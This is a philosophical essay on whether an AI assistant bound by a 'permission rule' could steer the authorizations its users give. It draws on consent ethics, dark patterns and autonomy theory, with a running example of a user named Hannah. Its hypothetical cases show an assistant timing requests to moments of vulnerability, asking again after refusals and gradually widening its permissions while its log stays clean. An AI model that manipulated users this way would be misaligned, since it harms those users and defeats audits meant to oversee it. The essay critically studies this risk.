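# Whether an AI That Needs Permission to Influence People Could Steer What They Permit

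## What it means to influence people only with their permission

AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation, can change what their users believe and do. Researchers have measured such changes in many laboratory studies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of AI. Some of this influence is welcome, as when an assistant persuades someone to see a doctor about a lump, and some is manipulation. Under one proposed safeguard, the permission rule, an assistant may influence a user only in ways that the user has authorized. An authorization is a user's permission for a stated kind of influence. The rule avoids the need to define the border between welcome influence and manipulation.

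Suppose a company sells such an assistant, and a user named Hannah opens its settings. One page lists four kinds of influence, each with a switch:

- encourage exercise
- challenge political views
- encourage longer use
- suggest changes to these settings

Hannah turns the first switch on, so the assistant may now remind her to go running. If she turns the second off, the assistant can still answer her questions about an election, but it may not set out to change her mind. She has some reason to be wary of the third, because the company may earn more the longer she stays, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products built to hold users' attention, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence. Unlike the others, the fourth switch concerns the page itself. With it on, the assistant may bring up the other three switches in conversation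 and suggest changes to them. Hannah's consent settings are the stored record of her authorizations, together with the screen or conversation in which she gives and changes them.

### Why a record might do better than a definition

A developer who wants to forbid manipulation outright needs to define it, but there is no agreed definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) bases its tests on the idea that manipulators deliberately get around a person's capacity to reason. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes rival accounts based on trickery or on pressure. Anyone who builds software to monitor an assistant for manipulation faces the same dispute, because they have to decide what the software should look for.

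A record of permissions seems to get around this, because two auditors with opposite theories of manipulation would still agree on whether a message was permitted. If the log shows a message sent at ten past seven on a Tuesday urging Hannah to go running, either auditor can look up whether the exercise switch was on at that moment.

The permission rule also lets people make different choices. Someone training for a marathon may want an assistant that nags, and someone recovering from an eating disorder may want one that never mentions exercise. A general ban on nagging would suit only the second person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. Less of their value is lost if each user decides which kinds of influence to allow.

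### The rule stated exactly

Under the permission rule, an AI system may exert an influence of kind K on a user only if the user has explicitly authorized K and has not since withdrawn that authorization.

A kind of influence pairs something about the user with a direction of change. "Encourage exercise", for example, pairs the amount Hannah moves with an increase. It is harder to say when a particular message belongs to a kind. If we judged by effects alone, nearly every answer would need permission, because a weather forecast may send Hannah out for a run and, as Steven Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, even plain true facts can change what a person wants. A more workable test is whether the system chose the message's content, wording or timing for its likely effect on the thing that kind of influence is meant to change.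 Under this test, the system can give Hannah the forecast she asked for without permission, but it needs permission to add that she has not run since Friday if it does so to get her to exercise.

This test loses some of the certainty that made the record attractive. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed attempts to establish what an AI system intends and found no consensus on how to do it, partly because a system's model of the world often can't be inspected. So an auditor can check whether a switch was on but may still have to argue about which switch applied to a message.

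Some messages belong to two kinds at once. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) describes a fitness app, Garmin Connect, that noted a drop in a user's daily steps with a graph and a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits". One of the habits is an advertisement for a $40 sleep program. Under the permission rule, a message needs an authorization for every kind it belongs to, so Hannah's exercise switch alone would not permit this one, because it is also an advertisement.

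The kinds of influence a person permits can be narrow or broad. At one extreme, the assistant would ask before each sentence, and nobody would use it. At the other, a single switch would allow any influence the assistant's software rated as good for her. *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews a long debate in medical ethics about the same choice. Bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient's general consent to whatever the physician thinks appropriate and prefer specific consent, though since 2018 United States regulations have let people who donate blood in a trial authorize its use in any future trial. Whoever writes a list of kinds decides where it falls between these extremes.

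The permission rule treats the switch Hannah never touched as no authorization, and it treats any kind of influence missing from the list the same way. Some medical policies do the opposite. They have hospitals test every incoming patient for HIV except those who explicitly decline, or take organs from the dead unless they had registered an objection. Defenders call this presumed consent. Eyal reports that critics call it a fiction, because silence expresses consent only where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest. No convention turns an unopened settings page into a wish to be influenced. Hannah has not refused any of these kinds of influence either, and she may never have scrolled down as far as the switch.

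### Consent and its conditions

The rule relies on an idea from moral philosophy, that consent is a power to make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) illustrates this with a borrowed car. If a friend asks for your car and you agree, you release your friend from a duty not to take it. Taking the car might still be wrong for some other reason, for instance because your family badly needs it that week. The same holds for influence, which is why the permission rule contains the words "only if". Hannah's authorization removes one objection to the assistant's reminders, but it would still be wrong for the assistant to invent a heart condition to get her running.

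Philosophers disagree about what consent consists of. Some hold that it happens entirely in the mind, when a person decides to waive a claim. Others hold that the person must also communicate the decision, or at least try to. On both views, tapping a switch is not enough, because the person who taps it must also have decided to waive the claim. The consent settings are therefore only evidence of consent, and they can mislead, since Hannah's nephew may have tapped the switch while playing with her phone.

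The conditions a person must meet to give valid permission are usually grouped into competence, information and voluntariness. Competence is the ability to make the decision in question. A six-year-old lacks it for most of the switches on Hannah's page, and Hannah herself may lack it while heavily sedated.

The information condition is more contested. Lies about relevant matters defeat consent on almost any account, and so does concealment meant to create a false impression, but accounts differ on how much the person must understand. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require only that a person understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. By this standard, Hannah need not know how a language model works, but she has not given consent if she thinks the switch changes the font size.

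Even the last item on that short list causes difficulty, because any act can be described in indefinitely many ways. A blood test can be described as "doing something to someone's body" or as a steel tube moving at a certain speed in a certain direction. Millum and Bromwich answer that the right description is the one that lets both parties see how the boundary between them will move. They test this on a patient who agrees to "a needle" for a muscle biopsy, imagines the thin kind used for blood tests, and gets a much thicker one. They argue that the two parties need not picture the same thing, since otherwise hardly anyone would ever communicate anything. The word "needle" alone doesn't settle what the patient agreed to either, since the patient has plainly not agreed to a gramophone needle. That depends on the meaning both sides take from the words in that setting.

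The setting "Challenge political views" raises the same problem. Hannah may take it to mean an occasional counterargument, while the company means a months-long campaign tailored to whatever influences her most. If so, she has authorized only what the two interpretations have in common, and the stored "on" doesn't show how little that is.

Consent must also be voluntary. The clearest failure is coercion, a threat to leave someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. If the company locked Hannah out of her own files until she accepted "encourage longer use", few people would take her acceptance seriously. Medical practice is stricter. When a physician invites her own patient into a study she runs, and the patient has good reason to fear worse care after refusing, the norm is to treat the consent as invalid even if nobody made a threat. Attractive offers are a less clear case. Bioethicists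 worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds judgment, but Eyal notes that philosophers who have examined the idea tend to think this happens less often than the worry implies.

Manipulation belongs on this list too. Noggle writes that medical ethicists widely hold that it undermines consent but agree far less about how to recognize it. In one of Eyal's examples, a doctor giving a prognosis puts the hopeful news at the beginning and again at the end to make the whole feel more hopeful. The doctor doesn't lie or leave anything out, and whether the arrangement alone weakens the patient's consent remains an open question.

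### The design of the asking

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named such arrangements choice architecture. The term covers the order, wording and colors of the options, the number of clicks each answer takes, and what happens if the person does nothing. Their best-known example is a cafeteria in which people tend to choose the food at eye level. Susser adds that a physical cafeteria looks the same to everyone, but the operator of a website or app can rearrange it for each visitor, using what the operator has learned about that person. An assistant could do this in conversation, for example by not mentioning the exercise switch for weeks and then raising it on the evening Hannah complains about her back.

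A default is what takes effect if the user makes no explicit choice. Carroll and colleagues note that the default on organ donor forms makes a large difference to how many people register, because changing it takes effort and people tend to leave things as they are. The permission rule sets every switch on Hannah's page to "off" by default.

A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users toward a choice that serves the designer, often against their own interest. For example, the company could ask Hannah for permission to "encourage longer use" with a large green button reading "Yes, keep me company" and, below it, the word "no" in pale gray on white. Hannah could still refuse, but she would have to notice the option first.

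Obstruction is a dark pattern that makes one option harder to reach. The company might let Hannah turn a switch on from the main screen but make her go through three menus to turn it off. Sunstein's word "sludge" means much the same thing; Noggle explains it as deliberately making an action harder than necessary so that fewer people choose it.

Hannah's settings page is imaginary, so nobody has studied it, but most internet users see something similar every day in cookie banners. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that the site or its advertisers can recognize the browser later. A cookie banner asks the visitor to allow this. European law requires consent for cookies that a site does not strictly need, and that consent must meet the standard of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The Rutgers AI Ethics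 Lab summarizes the standard as consent that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

The banner resembles Hannah's page in the ways that matter most here. The site asks for permission by category, often with separate switches for statistics and advertising, and stores the answer. It usually gains from a yes, and it also designs the question. The effect of a banner's design is also easy to measure. A researcher can show randomly chosen visitors versions that differ only in the position of one button or in one color, and count the clicks. Any reliable difference in the answers then comes from the design. The comparison is imperfect because most people want a banner out of the way so they can read the page behind it, whereas Hannah may think for a while about who gets to argue with her about politics. On the other hand, the AI asking Hannah can talk, unlike a banner, and has been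 in conversation with her for a year.

*Consent across power differentials* (Kumar, 2024) raises a version of this worry that does not depend on bad motives. Kumar imagines a babysitter who wants to respect a child's wishes but can predict from experience what the child will say it wants in different situations. The babysitter can also produce, perhaps unintentionally, any sign they might use to check that the child has really chosen. An assistant with a long record of Hannah's conversations could be in a similar position when it asks her to turn on a switch. The permission rule requires the assistant to get her authorization before influencing her, but asking for it can itself influence her. Can such a rule protect Hannah from being steered if the company or its assistant can steer what she authorizes?

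## The regress argument, premise by premise

Set out as an argument, the worry about how Hannah's assistant asks for permission has four premises:

1. The AI may exert an influence on a user only if the user has authorized that influence.
2. An authorization is a choice that the user makes through some process of asking.
3. Any asking in which the AI takes part influences that choice.
4. An authorization that results from unauthorized influence does not authorize anything.

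Suppose the assistant asks Hannah whether it may encourage her to exercise, and she says yes. By premise 3, the way it asked influenced her answer. By premises 1 and 4, her yes counts only if she had already authorized that influence, perhaps by saying yes to "may I ask you about exercise?" But the way the assistant asked that question also influenced her answer, so that influence needed a still earlier authorization. Every authorization therefore requires an earlier one, and since Hannah has answered only finitely many questions, she seems never to have authorized anything.

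The argument needs two assumptions beyond its premises. Premise 3 covers only requests for permission in which the AI takes part, so the series continues only if the AI takes part in every request. The last step also assumes that authorizations cannot support one another in a circle.

On Hannah's page the series becomes a loop, because the switch "suggest changes to these settings" is itself one of the settings. While it is off, the assistant may not suggest turning it on. The series would be endless only if the company split the switch into levels, with one permission to suggest changes to the other three switches, another to suggest changes to that permission, and so on. Either way, someone other than the assistant has to bring up the permission first. In most products that would be the company, through the setup screen.

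### Validity, causation and gradual expansion

The argument could be about whether Hannah's consent is valid, who really controls her settings, or how one permission leads to the next.

If the regress argument is about validity, it concerns whether the assistant wrongs Hannah when it acts on her yes. Premise 4 is then a moral claim, and the conditions in the endless series are moral conditions. No experiment could settle whether she has met them.

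As an argument about causation, the regress argument doesn't need premise 4. Hannah's exercise switch is on partly because her back hurts and partly because the assistant brought the subject up on the evening she complained about it. She might not have turned it on if the assistant had asked a week later or in different words. This version involves no infinite regress, and its strength depends on how large such effects are. If rewording a request changes 2 answers in 100, the company has little control over what its users authorize, but if it changes 60, the settings depend more on the company than on the users. Experiments on cookie banners measure effects of this kind.

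Gradual expansion runs forward in time instead of backward. Suppose that in January Hannah finds the settings page herself, reads all of it, and turns on only "suggest changes to these settings". This authorization is about as sound as one can be. A week later she mentions her back, and the assistant suggests turning on "encourage exercise", as it is now allowed to do. She agrees, starts running, feels better and gives the assistant some of the credit. In March it suggests "encourage longer use", saying that a longer chat each evening would help it plan her training. She trusts it more than she did in January, so she agrees to this too. The assistant may now work at keeping her in conversation. With more evenings to choose from, it finds one when she is annoyed about a local election and would welcome an argument, and by June all four switches are on.

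Every message had the authorization it needed when the assistant sent it, so an auditor would find no violation in the log. But if someone had shown Hannah the page in January with all four switches on and asked whether she wanted that, she might well have said no. The process ends after three steps, so it is not an infinite regress. It also doesn't depend on premise 3 or premise 4, so refuting them would not rule it out.

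The problem gets worse when the assistant can ask repeatedly. A switch that Hannah turns on stays on until she turns it off, but the permission rule doesn't prevent the assistant from asking again after she refuses. If she would agree to a certain suggestion one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that she has agreed at least once after twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Real users get irritated, which would lower the chance, but an assistant that learns on which evenings a user is most likely to agree would raise it.

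### Which influences need permission

Premise 1 excludes trivial influences as long as "influence" has the narrow meaning from the previous section, which covers only what the system chose for its likely effect. But the argument then needs the same meaning in premise 3, where it creates a problem. Every way of asking affects the answer, if only because the options have to appear in some order, but that doesn't mean anyone chose the order for its effect.

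Suppose the company's programmers list the four switches alphabetically and never look at the results. "Challenge political views" comes first and may get a few extra yeses because of it. On the narrow meaning, nobody needed Hannah's permission for this, so the regress stops at that screen. It starts again if the programmers try several orders and keep the one that gets the most yeses. An assistant that has learned from users' reactions how to phrase its requests is harder to classify, because no person chose the phrasing, but the assistant learned it because it works. Kumar's babysitter, who may produce a child's signs of agreement without meaning to, is a similar case. Premise 3 is therefore most secure for systems that somebody has tuned, deliberately or not, to get a yes.

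One could also exempt requests for permission from premise 1, so that the regress never starts. This seems right for a friend who asks once to borrow your car and accepts the answer. The friend does you no wrong by asking, even though refusing is a little awkward. But for an assistant that has a year of Hannah's conversations and can ask any number of times, the exemption would allow much of the influence the rule was meant to prevent, unless another rule restricted how it may ask.

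Premise 2 is not quite true. Hannah might say "you should nag me more" halfway through a run, without having been asked anything. Any influence would then lie in what the assistant told her about running over the past year, so dropping premise 2 does not remove the difficulty. *Filling a Typical Gap in a Regress Argument* (Wieland 2011) quotes the philosopher David Armstrong, who compared people stuck in a regress to a man who presses down a bulge in a carpet and finds that it has come up somewhere else.

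### Taking the AI out of the asking

Premise 3 gives an obvious way out, which is to keep the AI away from the question. A custodian, a party other than the influencing system, could ask for, store and enforce Hannah's authorizations. If the custodian asks before Hannah first talks to the assistant, the assistant has had no chance to shape her answer, but a year later it may already have done so, even if it takes no part in the asking.

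Even a custodian with good timing may pressure Hannah to say yes for its own reasons. Does her consent to the assistant's influence still count if the assistant did nothing to pressure her? Philosophers have debated a harsher version, in which one person threatens you into consenting to something a second person will do.

Kiener, in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the validity of consent depends on how its recipient behaves, not on the third party's coercion by itself. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, holds that consent is invalid when illegitimate threats control a person's decision, no matter who makes the threats. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that such consent is partially valid and cannot be fully valid.

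These papers are about threats, which are more serious than a misleading screen. Still, on Millum's view at least, the assistant's own innocence would not be enough to validate an authorization that someone else had extracted. Kiener's view is more favorable to custodians, but it requires looking at the company that receives the permission, and that company may well have chosen the custodian. Partial validity fits many real cases better than a simple yes or no, but it fits the consent settings badly because a switch is either on or off.

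### How much influence consent can survive

Premise 4 looks too strong. People often consent under influences they never authorized, such as a friend's enthusiasm or a parent's example, and nobody thinks all this consent is void. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew points out that nearly all our preferences form partly under outside influence, so outside influence alone can't invalidate consent. He looks instead at how the preference formed.

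In one of Pettigrew's cases, you offer a guest an ornament from your shelf because you always want others to have what they want. You are like that because your family punished you whenever you wanted something for yourself. The preference is really yours, but it still seems wrong for the guest to take the ornament. In another case, Holt has never wanted children and agrees to have one only to escape pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work of raising it, and Holt comes to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, even though unjust pressure started the process. Pettigrew treats the cases differently because close attention to the child left Holt room to make up their own mind, while the fear of punishment left you very little.

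Something like Holt's case could happen to Hannah. Suppose that for a month the assistant nags her to go running while the exercise switch is off, breaking the permission rule each time. She goes, finds that she loves running, and turns the switch on. The earlier nagging was still wrong, but it is hard to deny that her yes authorizes tomorrow's reminder. If it does, premise 4 is false as stated.

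Pettigrew's third case would support the opposite conclusion. A patient agrees to risky surgery after growing up in a society where everything from novels to school lessons taught that only productive lives have value. The patient was free to think otherwise but had never encountered another view. An assistant that showed Hannah only one side of a question for a year could put her in the same position without threatening her or lying to her.

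A weaker premise 4 would say that an authorization fails if it results from influence that left the user too little room, or too little information, to decide for herself. Asking in a way that leaves her enough of both would then need no earlier permission, so the argument would no longer produce an endless series. But someone would have to say which influences leave enough room, and that is very close to the definition of manipulation that the permission rule was supposed to make unnecessary. According to Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists' disagreement about that definition is plainest over nudges, which are small changes in how a choice appears. The designer of a settings page has to make decisions about exactly these details.

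A list of forbidden methods would be easier to write than a definition. Commenters on the web forum LessWrong discussed this approach in an early exchange about a superintelligent AI that needs human consent for its plans. One called it "simply silly: neither safe nor efficient" to require consent while leaving the AI free to coerce it through superstimuli, which are experiences far more attractive than any people normally have. Another replied that coercion comes in degrees. Even an AI that never lied, threatened, left anything out or created an addiction could present a plan so that people accepted it fairly easily. It could offer a clear analogy for something they would otherwise find horrifying, or introduce the idea in small steps. A commenter then agreed but doubted that this settled the matter, because a plan's having horrified someone beforehand may not be a good enough reason to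 reject it.

The slow approach in that reply is also gradual expansion, but with honest steps. The doubt about horror has some merit too, since Holt might have been dismayed, before having a first child, at how parenthood would change Holt. But Holt changed through years with an actual child. Until the people in the LessWrong example agree to the plan, they have only the AI's presentation of it, so a ban on lies and threats doesn't give them the direct experience that changed Holt.

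### When an endless series does harm

Not every infinite regress is a defect in a theory. Every natural number has a successor, which has its own successor, and hardly anyone considers this a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* contrasts this with the claim that every event was caused by an earlier one. That regress has the same structure, but there is good evidence that past time is finite, and some reason to think that a finite past can't contain infinitely many events. Nolan argued in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* (2001) that regresses can go wrong for several different reasons. The authorization regress, in its validity reading, seems to go wrong for two reasons.

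One is that Hannah has had the app for a year, so her authorizations are more like events than numbers. This alone might be manageable, because she could cover infinitely many levels with one statement, such as "I authorize this question, and your asking me to authorize it, and so on without end".

The more serious problem is explaining where that one statement would get its force. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Anne now has a bag of sugar and nobody is a bag short, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. If premise 4 is right, authorizations borrow their force in the same way. Hannah's agreement to exercise reminders counts only because her agreement to be asked about them counted, and that agreement counted only because of an earlier one.

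Some philosophers think the sugar comparison proves less than it seems to. Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it makes it so. Either all of them are active or none are, and both arrangements are consistent. If all are active, each object's state has an explanation, but nothing explains why the row is active at all. Ricki Bliss argues that a regress is harmless if we want only to explain each member, but harmful if we want to know where the property came from in the first place. With authorizations, we want to know where the authority came from. An auditor who had read through an endless series of Hannah's permissions would still not know whether all were valid or all were void.

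In *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*, Wieland uses Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians to distinguish two conclusions that a harmful regress can support. The first is that a general claim is false. Suppose every unreliable person has a guardian and every guardian is unreliable. Then there must be infinitely many guardians, so if the world contains only 19, it is false that every unreliable person has one. The second is that a remedy fails. If hiring a guardian works only once you have had that guardian guarded, you never get anyone guarded by hiring guardians.

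The authorization argument is more convincing in this second form. It shows that asking for permission cannot by itself make an influence legitimate, because the asking would have to be legitimate first. Some influence may still be legitimate, and Hannah's switches may still be useful, because something other than permission might make the asking acceptable.

### A stopping point, a circle or an unending series

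Löwenstein (2016), in *A Uniform Account of Regress Problems*, analyzes every regress problem as five claims that cannot all be true, although any four of them can. For authorizations they would be these:

- Some authorizations are valid.
- Every valid authorization owes its validity to permission for the asking that led to it.
- That permission is itself an authorization and must be valid too.
- An endless chain of authorizations does not make any of them valid.
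- A circle of authorizations does not make any of them valid.

Giving up the first claim means accepting that Hannah never consents to any influence. Few people would accept that, and the same reasoning would cast doubt on her consent to surgery.

Stopping the series at a fixed point means giving up the second claim or the third. Hannah's first yes, at installation, might be valid with no permission behind it. Or the asking might be acceptable because it followed a public rule about wording and frequency, not because Hannah authorized it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought the regress of guardians usually ends somewhere in practice. His *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007) mentions parking lots with devices that slash the tires of cars leaving by the wrong exit, which need no guard. He thought people who enforce rules honestly because they believe in them, such as some judges, were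 more important.

A software lock that keeps the assistant from flipping Hannah's switches would be like the parking-lot device. The assistant could still persuade her to flip them, so the lock is only part of a stopping point. The stopping point also needs a rule about what the assistant may say to her, and someone other than Hannah has to choose that rule and defend the choice.

Authorizations could instead support each other in a circle. After Hannah has turned on a switch, the company could ask whether she approves of how the assistant got her to do it. If the same influence produced both answers, the second adds no support. A better version considers all the evidence together, much as Laurence BonJour argued that beliefs are justified by belonging to a coherent system. Perhaps Hannah's settings are good evidence of her wishes if they fit her past refusals, her habits and what she tells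 her sister. Such a check would catch a single odd answer obtained on a bad evening. It would be less useful against a year of steady influence, because a thoroughly persuaded person is consistent too. A similar problem arises in the philosophy of autonomy, where Harry Frankfurt appealed to people's desires about their own desires and Gary Watson asked what gave those higher desires any special authority.

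The remaining option is an unending series. Peter Klein defends one for beliefs. He holds that a further reason must always be available, but that a reason can make a belief probable before anyone has justified the reason itself. Similarly, Hannah could always question how the assistant asked her, and then question the answer, with no need to finish. For this to work, each authorization must have some merit that does not depend on the next, such as that refusing was as easy as agreeing. That merit would provide most of the justification, and the endless series would add only a right to keep checking.

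Löwenstein describes a related view in which a belief counts as justified until someone challenges it, and only then needs a reason. Courts and banks treat signatures roughly this way. Hannah's authorizations could be treated the same way, and for most of them this would probably serve her well. But she is the person best placed to challenge them, and she is unlikely to challenge an influence she did not notice.

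## The same regress in theories of personal autonomy

Philosophers ran into a regress of the same shape in the 1970s, when they tried to explain what makes a person autonomous. An autonomous person governs herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as acting on considerations and desires that belong to her authentic self, rather than ones somebody simply imposed on her. It is hard to say what makes a desire her own. One popular answer is that she endorses it, but then the same question applies to the endorsement, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) frames the problem in terms of authorization, as the question of under what conditions a person authorizes the attitudes that produce her lower-order authorizations.

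In these theories, the whole series occurs within one person's mind, whereas Hannah's involves a company and its assistant. The replies to the regress are still useful to her because each tries to end the series without adding another permission.

### Wanting to want something

The best-known version comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Gary Watson reprinted in the anthology *Free Will* (Watson, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them, but has no wish to act on it. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he calls a creature that has none a "wanton".

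Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the second desire. When the craving prevails, this addict can sensibly say that a force other than their own moved them, even though the craving is theirs. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire prevails. Frankfurt later adds a willing addict, who is delighted with the addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. This addict's will isn't free, because the craving would prevail even if the addict didn't want it to, but Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be responsible for doing so.

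Hannah's consent settings record something close to second-order volitions. By turning on "encourage exercise", she says she wants her desire to run to win more often. Suppose that by June she loves her long evening chats and would turn "encourage longer use" back on if a software update reset it. She would then resemble the willing addict, and Frankfurt's early account would give her no grounds for disowning the setting.

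Frankfurt saw that the orders of desire could go on forever. He answered that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. If someone wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on work, they can properly reply that no question about a third-order desire arises.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) called this reply arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to move to a higher order of desire. Second-order volitions are just desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds "contenders". A person might also be a wanton about them, not caring which of her second-order desires prevails.

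Watson's alternative separates wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, define a good and defensible life. Watson argues that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should win, so they don't need higher and higher orders of desire. They can use some of their values to criticize other values, but they can't step outside all of them at once.

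This gives Hannah a usable test. If she turned on "encourage longer use" one lonely evening, but on Sunday morning would say she wants to spend her evenings with her sister, the setting doesn't express her values. The test works less well if a year of conversation with the AI has changed what she would say then.

Watson later conceded the general point in the introduction to *Free Will*, asking whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it assigns them, might have second-order volitions that work well. A footnote adds that the difficulty applies equally to Watson's own account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and describes someone manipulating a person's brain so that each of her endorsements is highly responsive to reasons. This case is harder to answer than Watson's 1975 objection, which asked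 why a higher desire should have any special authority, because the manipulation is a positive reason to think that it has none. Any approval that the assistant talked Hannah into would be suspect for the same reason.

The same encyclopedia entry considers ending the series at an attitude that nobody can disown, the desire to have power over one's own motives, but finds it unsuitable. If that desire lies behind everything a person does, it is also there when she fails to govern herself, so its presence doesn't show that she is governing herself. Hannah's wish to run her own settings page was behind both the switch she turned on alone in January and the three that the assistant suggested afterward.

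### Being satisfied

Frankfurt came to agree that a desire gets no authority from its rank. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll 2004) describes two further answers he gave. In the first, he compares commitment to arithmetic. Someone works out a sum, checks it a few times, then adopts the result without reservation, believing that any further accurate check would confirm it. Frankfurt argued that stopping there is not arbitrary, because no conflict or doubt remains.

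The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a person who learned as a child that seven times eight is fifty-four will get the same wrong answer at every check without doubting it.

Frankfurt's second answer replaced decision with satisfaction, since people can make decisions that they don't identify with. A person is satisfied with a higher-order desire if she has no interest in changing it, even if she doesn't judge it good or choose to keep it. This seems to stop the regress, because a lack of interest in change is not a further desire that would itself need endorsement.

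Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person now looks very much like the wanton, and that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects to Frankfurt's method because it relies on the attitudes of the very person whose identification with her desires is in question. There is also some doubt about what the later account is meant to explain. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed a shift from the ownership of desires, as a precondition for moral appraisal, toward an ideal of psychic health. Satisfaction may well be part of a healthy mind, but it does not follow that a person's satisfaction gives anyone else permission to do something.

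On the satisfaction account, Hannah's June settings would be valid as long as she can look at all four switches and feel no wish to change them. Any influence would then validate itself if it left people content with having undergone it, and the more thoroughly it worked, the safer the company's position would be.

Frankfurt did not think this dependence on the present was a mistake. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he holds that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whether or not they caused themselves to be that way. On his view, responsibility depends on our current effort to manage ourselves, not on "the story of how we came to be" as we are. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he had already considered a manipulator who deliberately makes another person a willing addict. He concluded that both may be fully responsible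 when the addict takes the drug, and compared them to two people who flick two switches at the same instant, when either switch alone would have turned on the light.

This seems right about responsibility. If Hannah forgets her sister's birthday because she spent the evening chatting, she can't put all the blame on the assistant. But the permission rule concerns whether the company may go on influencing her. The other half of Frankfurt's footnote matters more for that question, because the company is fully responsible too, and a party that deliberately produced a wish is badly placed to cite it as permission.

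### Looking at how the endorsement arose

Other philosophers kept the idea of endorsement and added conditions on how it comes about. In *Disputing Autonomy*, Anderson (2008) calls this second kind of response to the regress procedural and names Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele as examples.

Dworkin requires procedural independence. A person must identify with her desires, and that identification must not result from manipulation or other means that subvert her ability to reflect. This ends the regress because freedom from manipulation is a fact about the endorsement's history and needs no endorsement itself. But someone then has to separate the influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an account which merely stipulates that some influences "interfere" does not explain why those influences, and not others,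 threaten self-government.

Under Dworkin's condition, Hannah's exercise switch would be valid unless the assistant manipulated her into turning it on. This is sensible, and most people would probably accept it. But two auditors with rival theories of manipulation would disagree about whether the assistant manipulated her on the evening when it waited for her to mention her back, and the permission rule was supposed to prevent that disagreement.

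Some writers think procedural independence is too weak a requirement. They also require what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls substantive independence, under which a person must be free of constraint by others while she forms her desires and plans, even if she entered her situation voluntarily. In the case of gradual expansion, Hannah turned on "suggest changes to these settings" herself, but a defender of substantive independence could object to the arrangement if it left the assistant with enough power over her later choices. The encyclopedia objects that such a theory would deny autonomy to anyone who freely and rationally chooses to live under another's authority. A woman who joins a strict religious order would not count as autonomous, and the word would describe only the lives that the theorist approves of.

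Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, suggests a way between these positions by looking at deference over time. A person may choose to defer, even to submit, if she shows enough competence and authorization when the deference begins, while it continues, or both. If meeting these conditions at the start is enough, Hannah's authorization in January covers everything that followed. If the arrangement needs authorization as it continues, someone has to ask her again in June, after the assistant has had five months to affect her answer.

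Christman's test relies on the person's own response to how a desire developed. Roughly, the desire is her own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman 2025) describes the conditions as stringent, and they exclude endorsement given in circumstances that effectively prevent any reflection.

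A company could run something like this test. It could show Hannah the record of each switch, including what she had said that evening, what the assistant replied and how many times it had raised the subject before. She might not mind the entry about her back but be appalled to learn that the assistant had waited for an evening when she was annoyed about a local election before it suggested "challenge political views". The political setting would then fail the test without anyone having to define manipulation.

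By the time Hannah reads the record, the events in it have already shaped her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics of endorsement theories argue that a manipulated or oppressed person's reflective judgments may be just as tainted as her everyday decisions. After a year with the assistant, Hannah may think that choosing the right moment is simply what a considerate friend does. Christman's further condition would not obviously help her, since she can still reflect, but with some standards that the assistant supplied. Someone also has to write the summary of the record, which brings back the problem of choice architecture.

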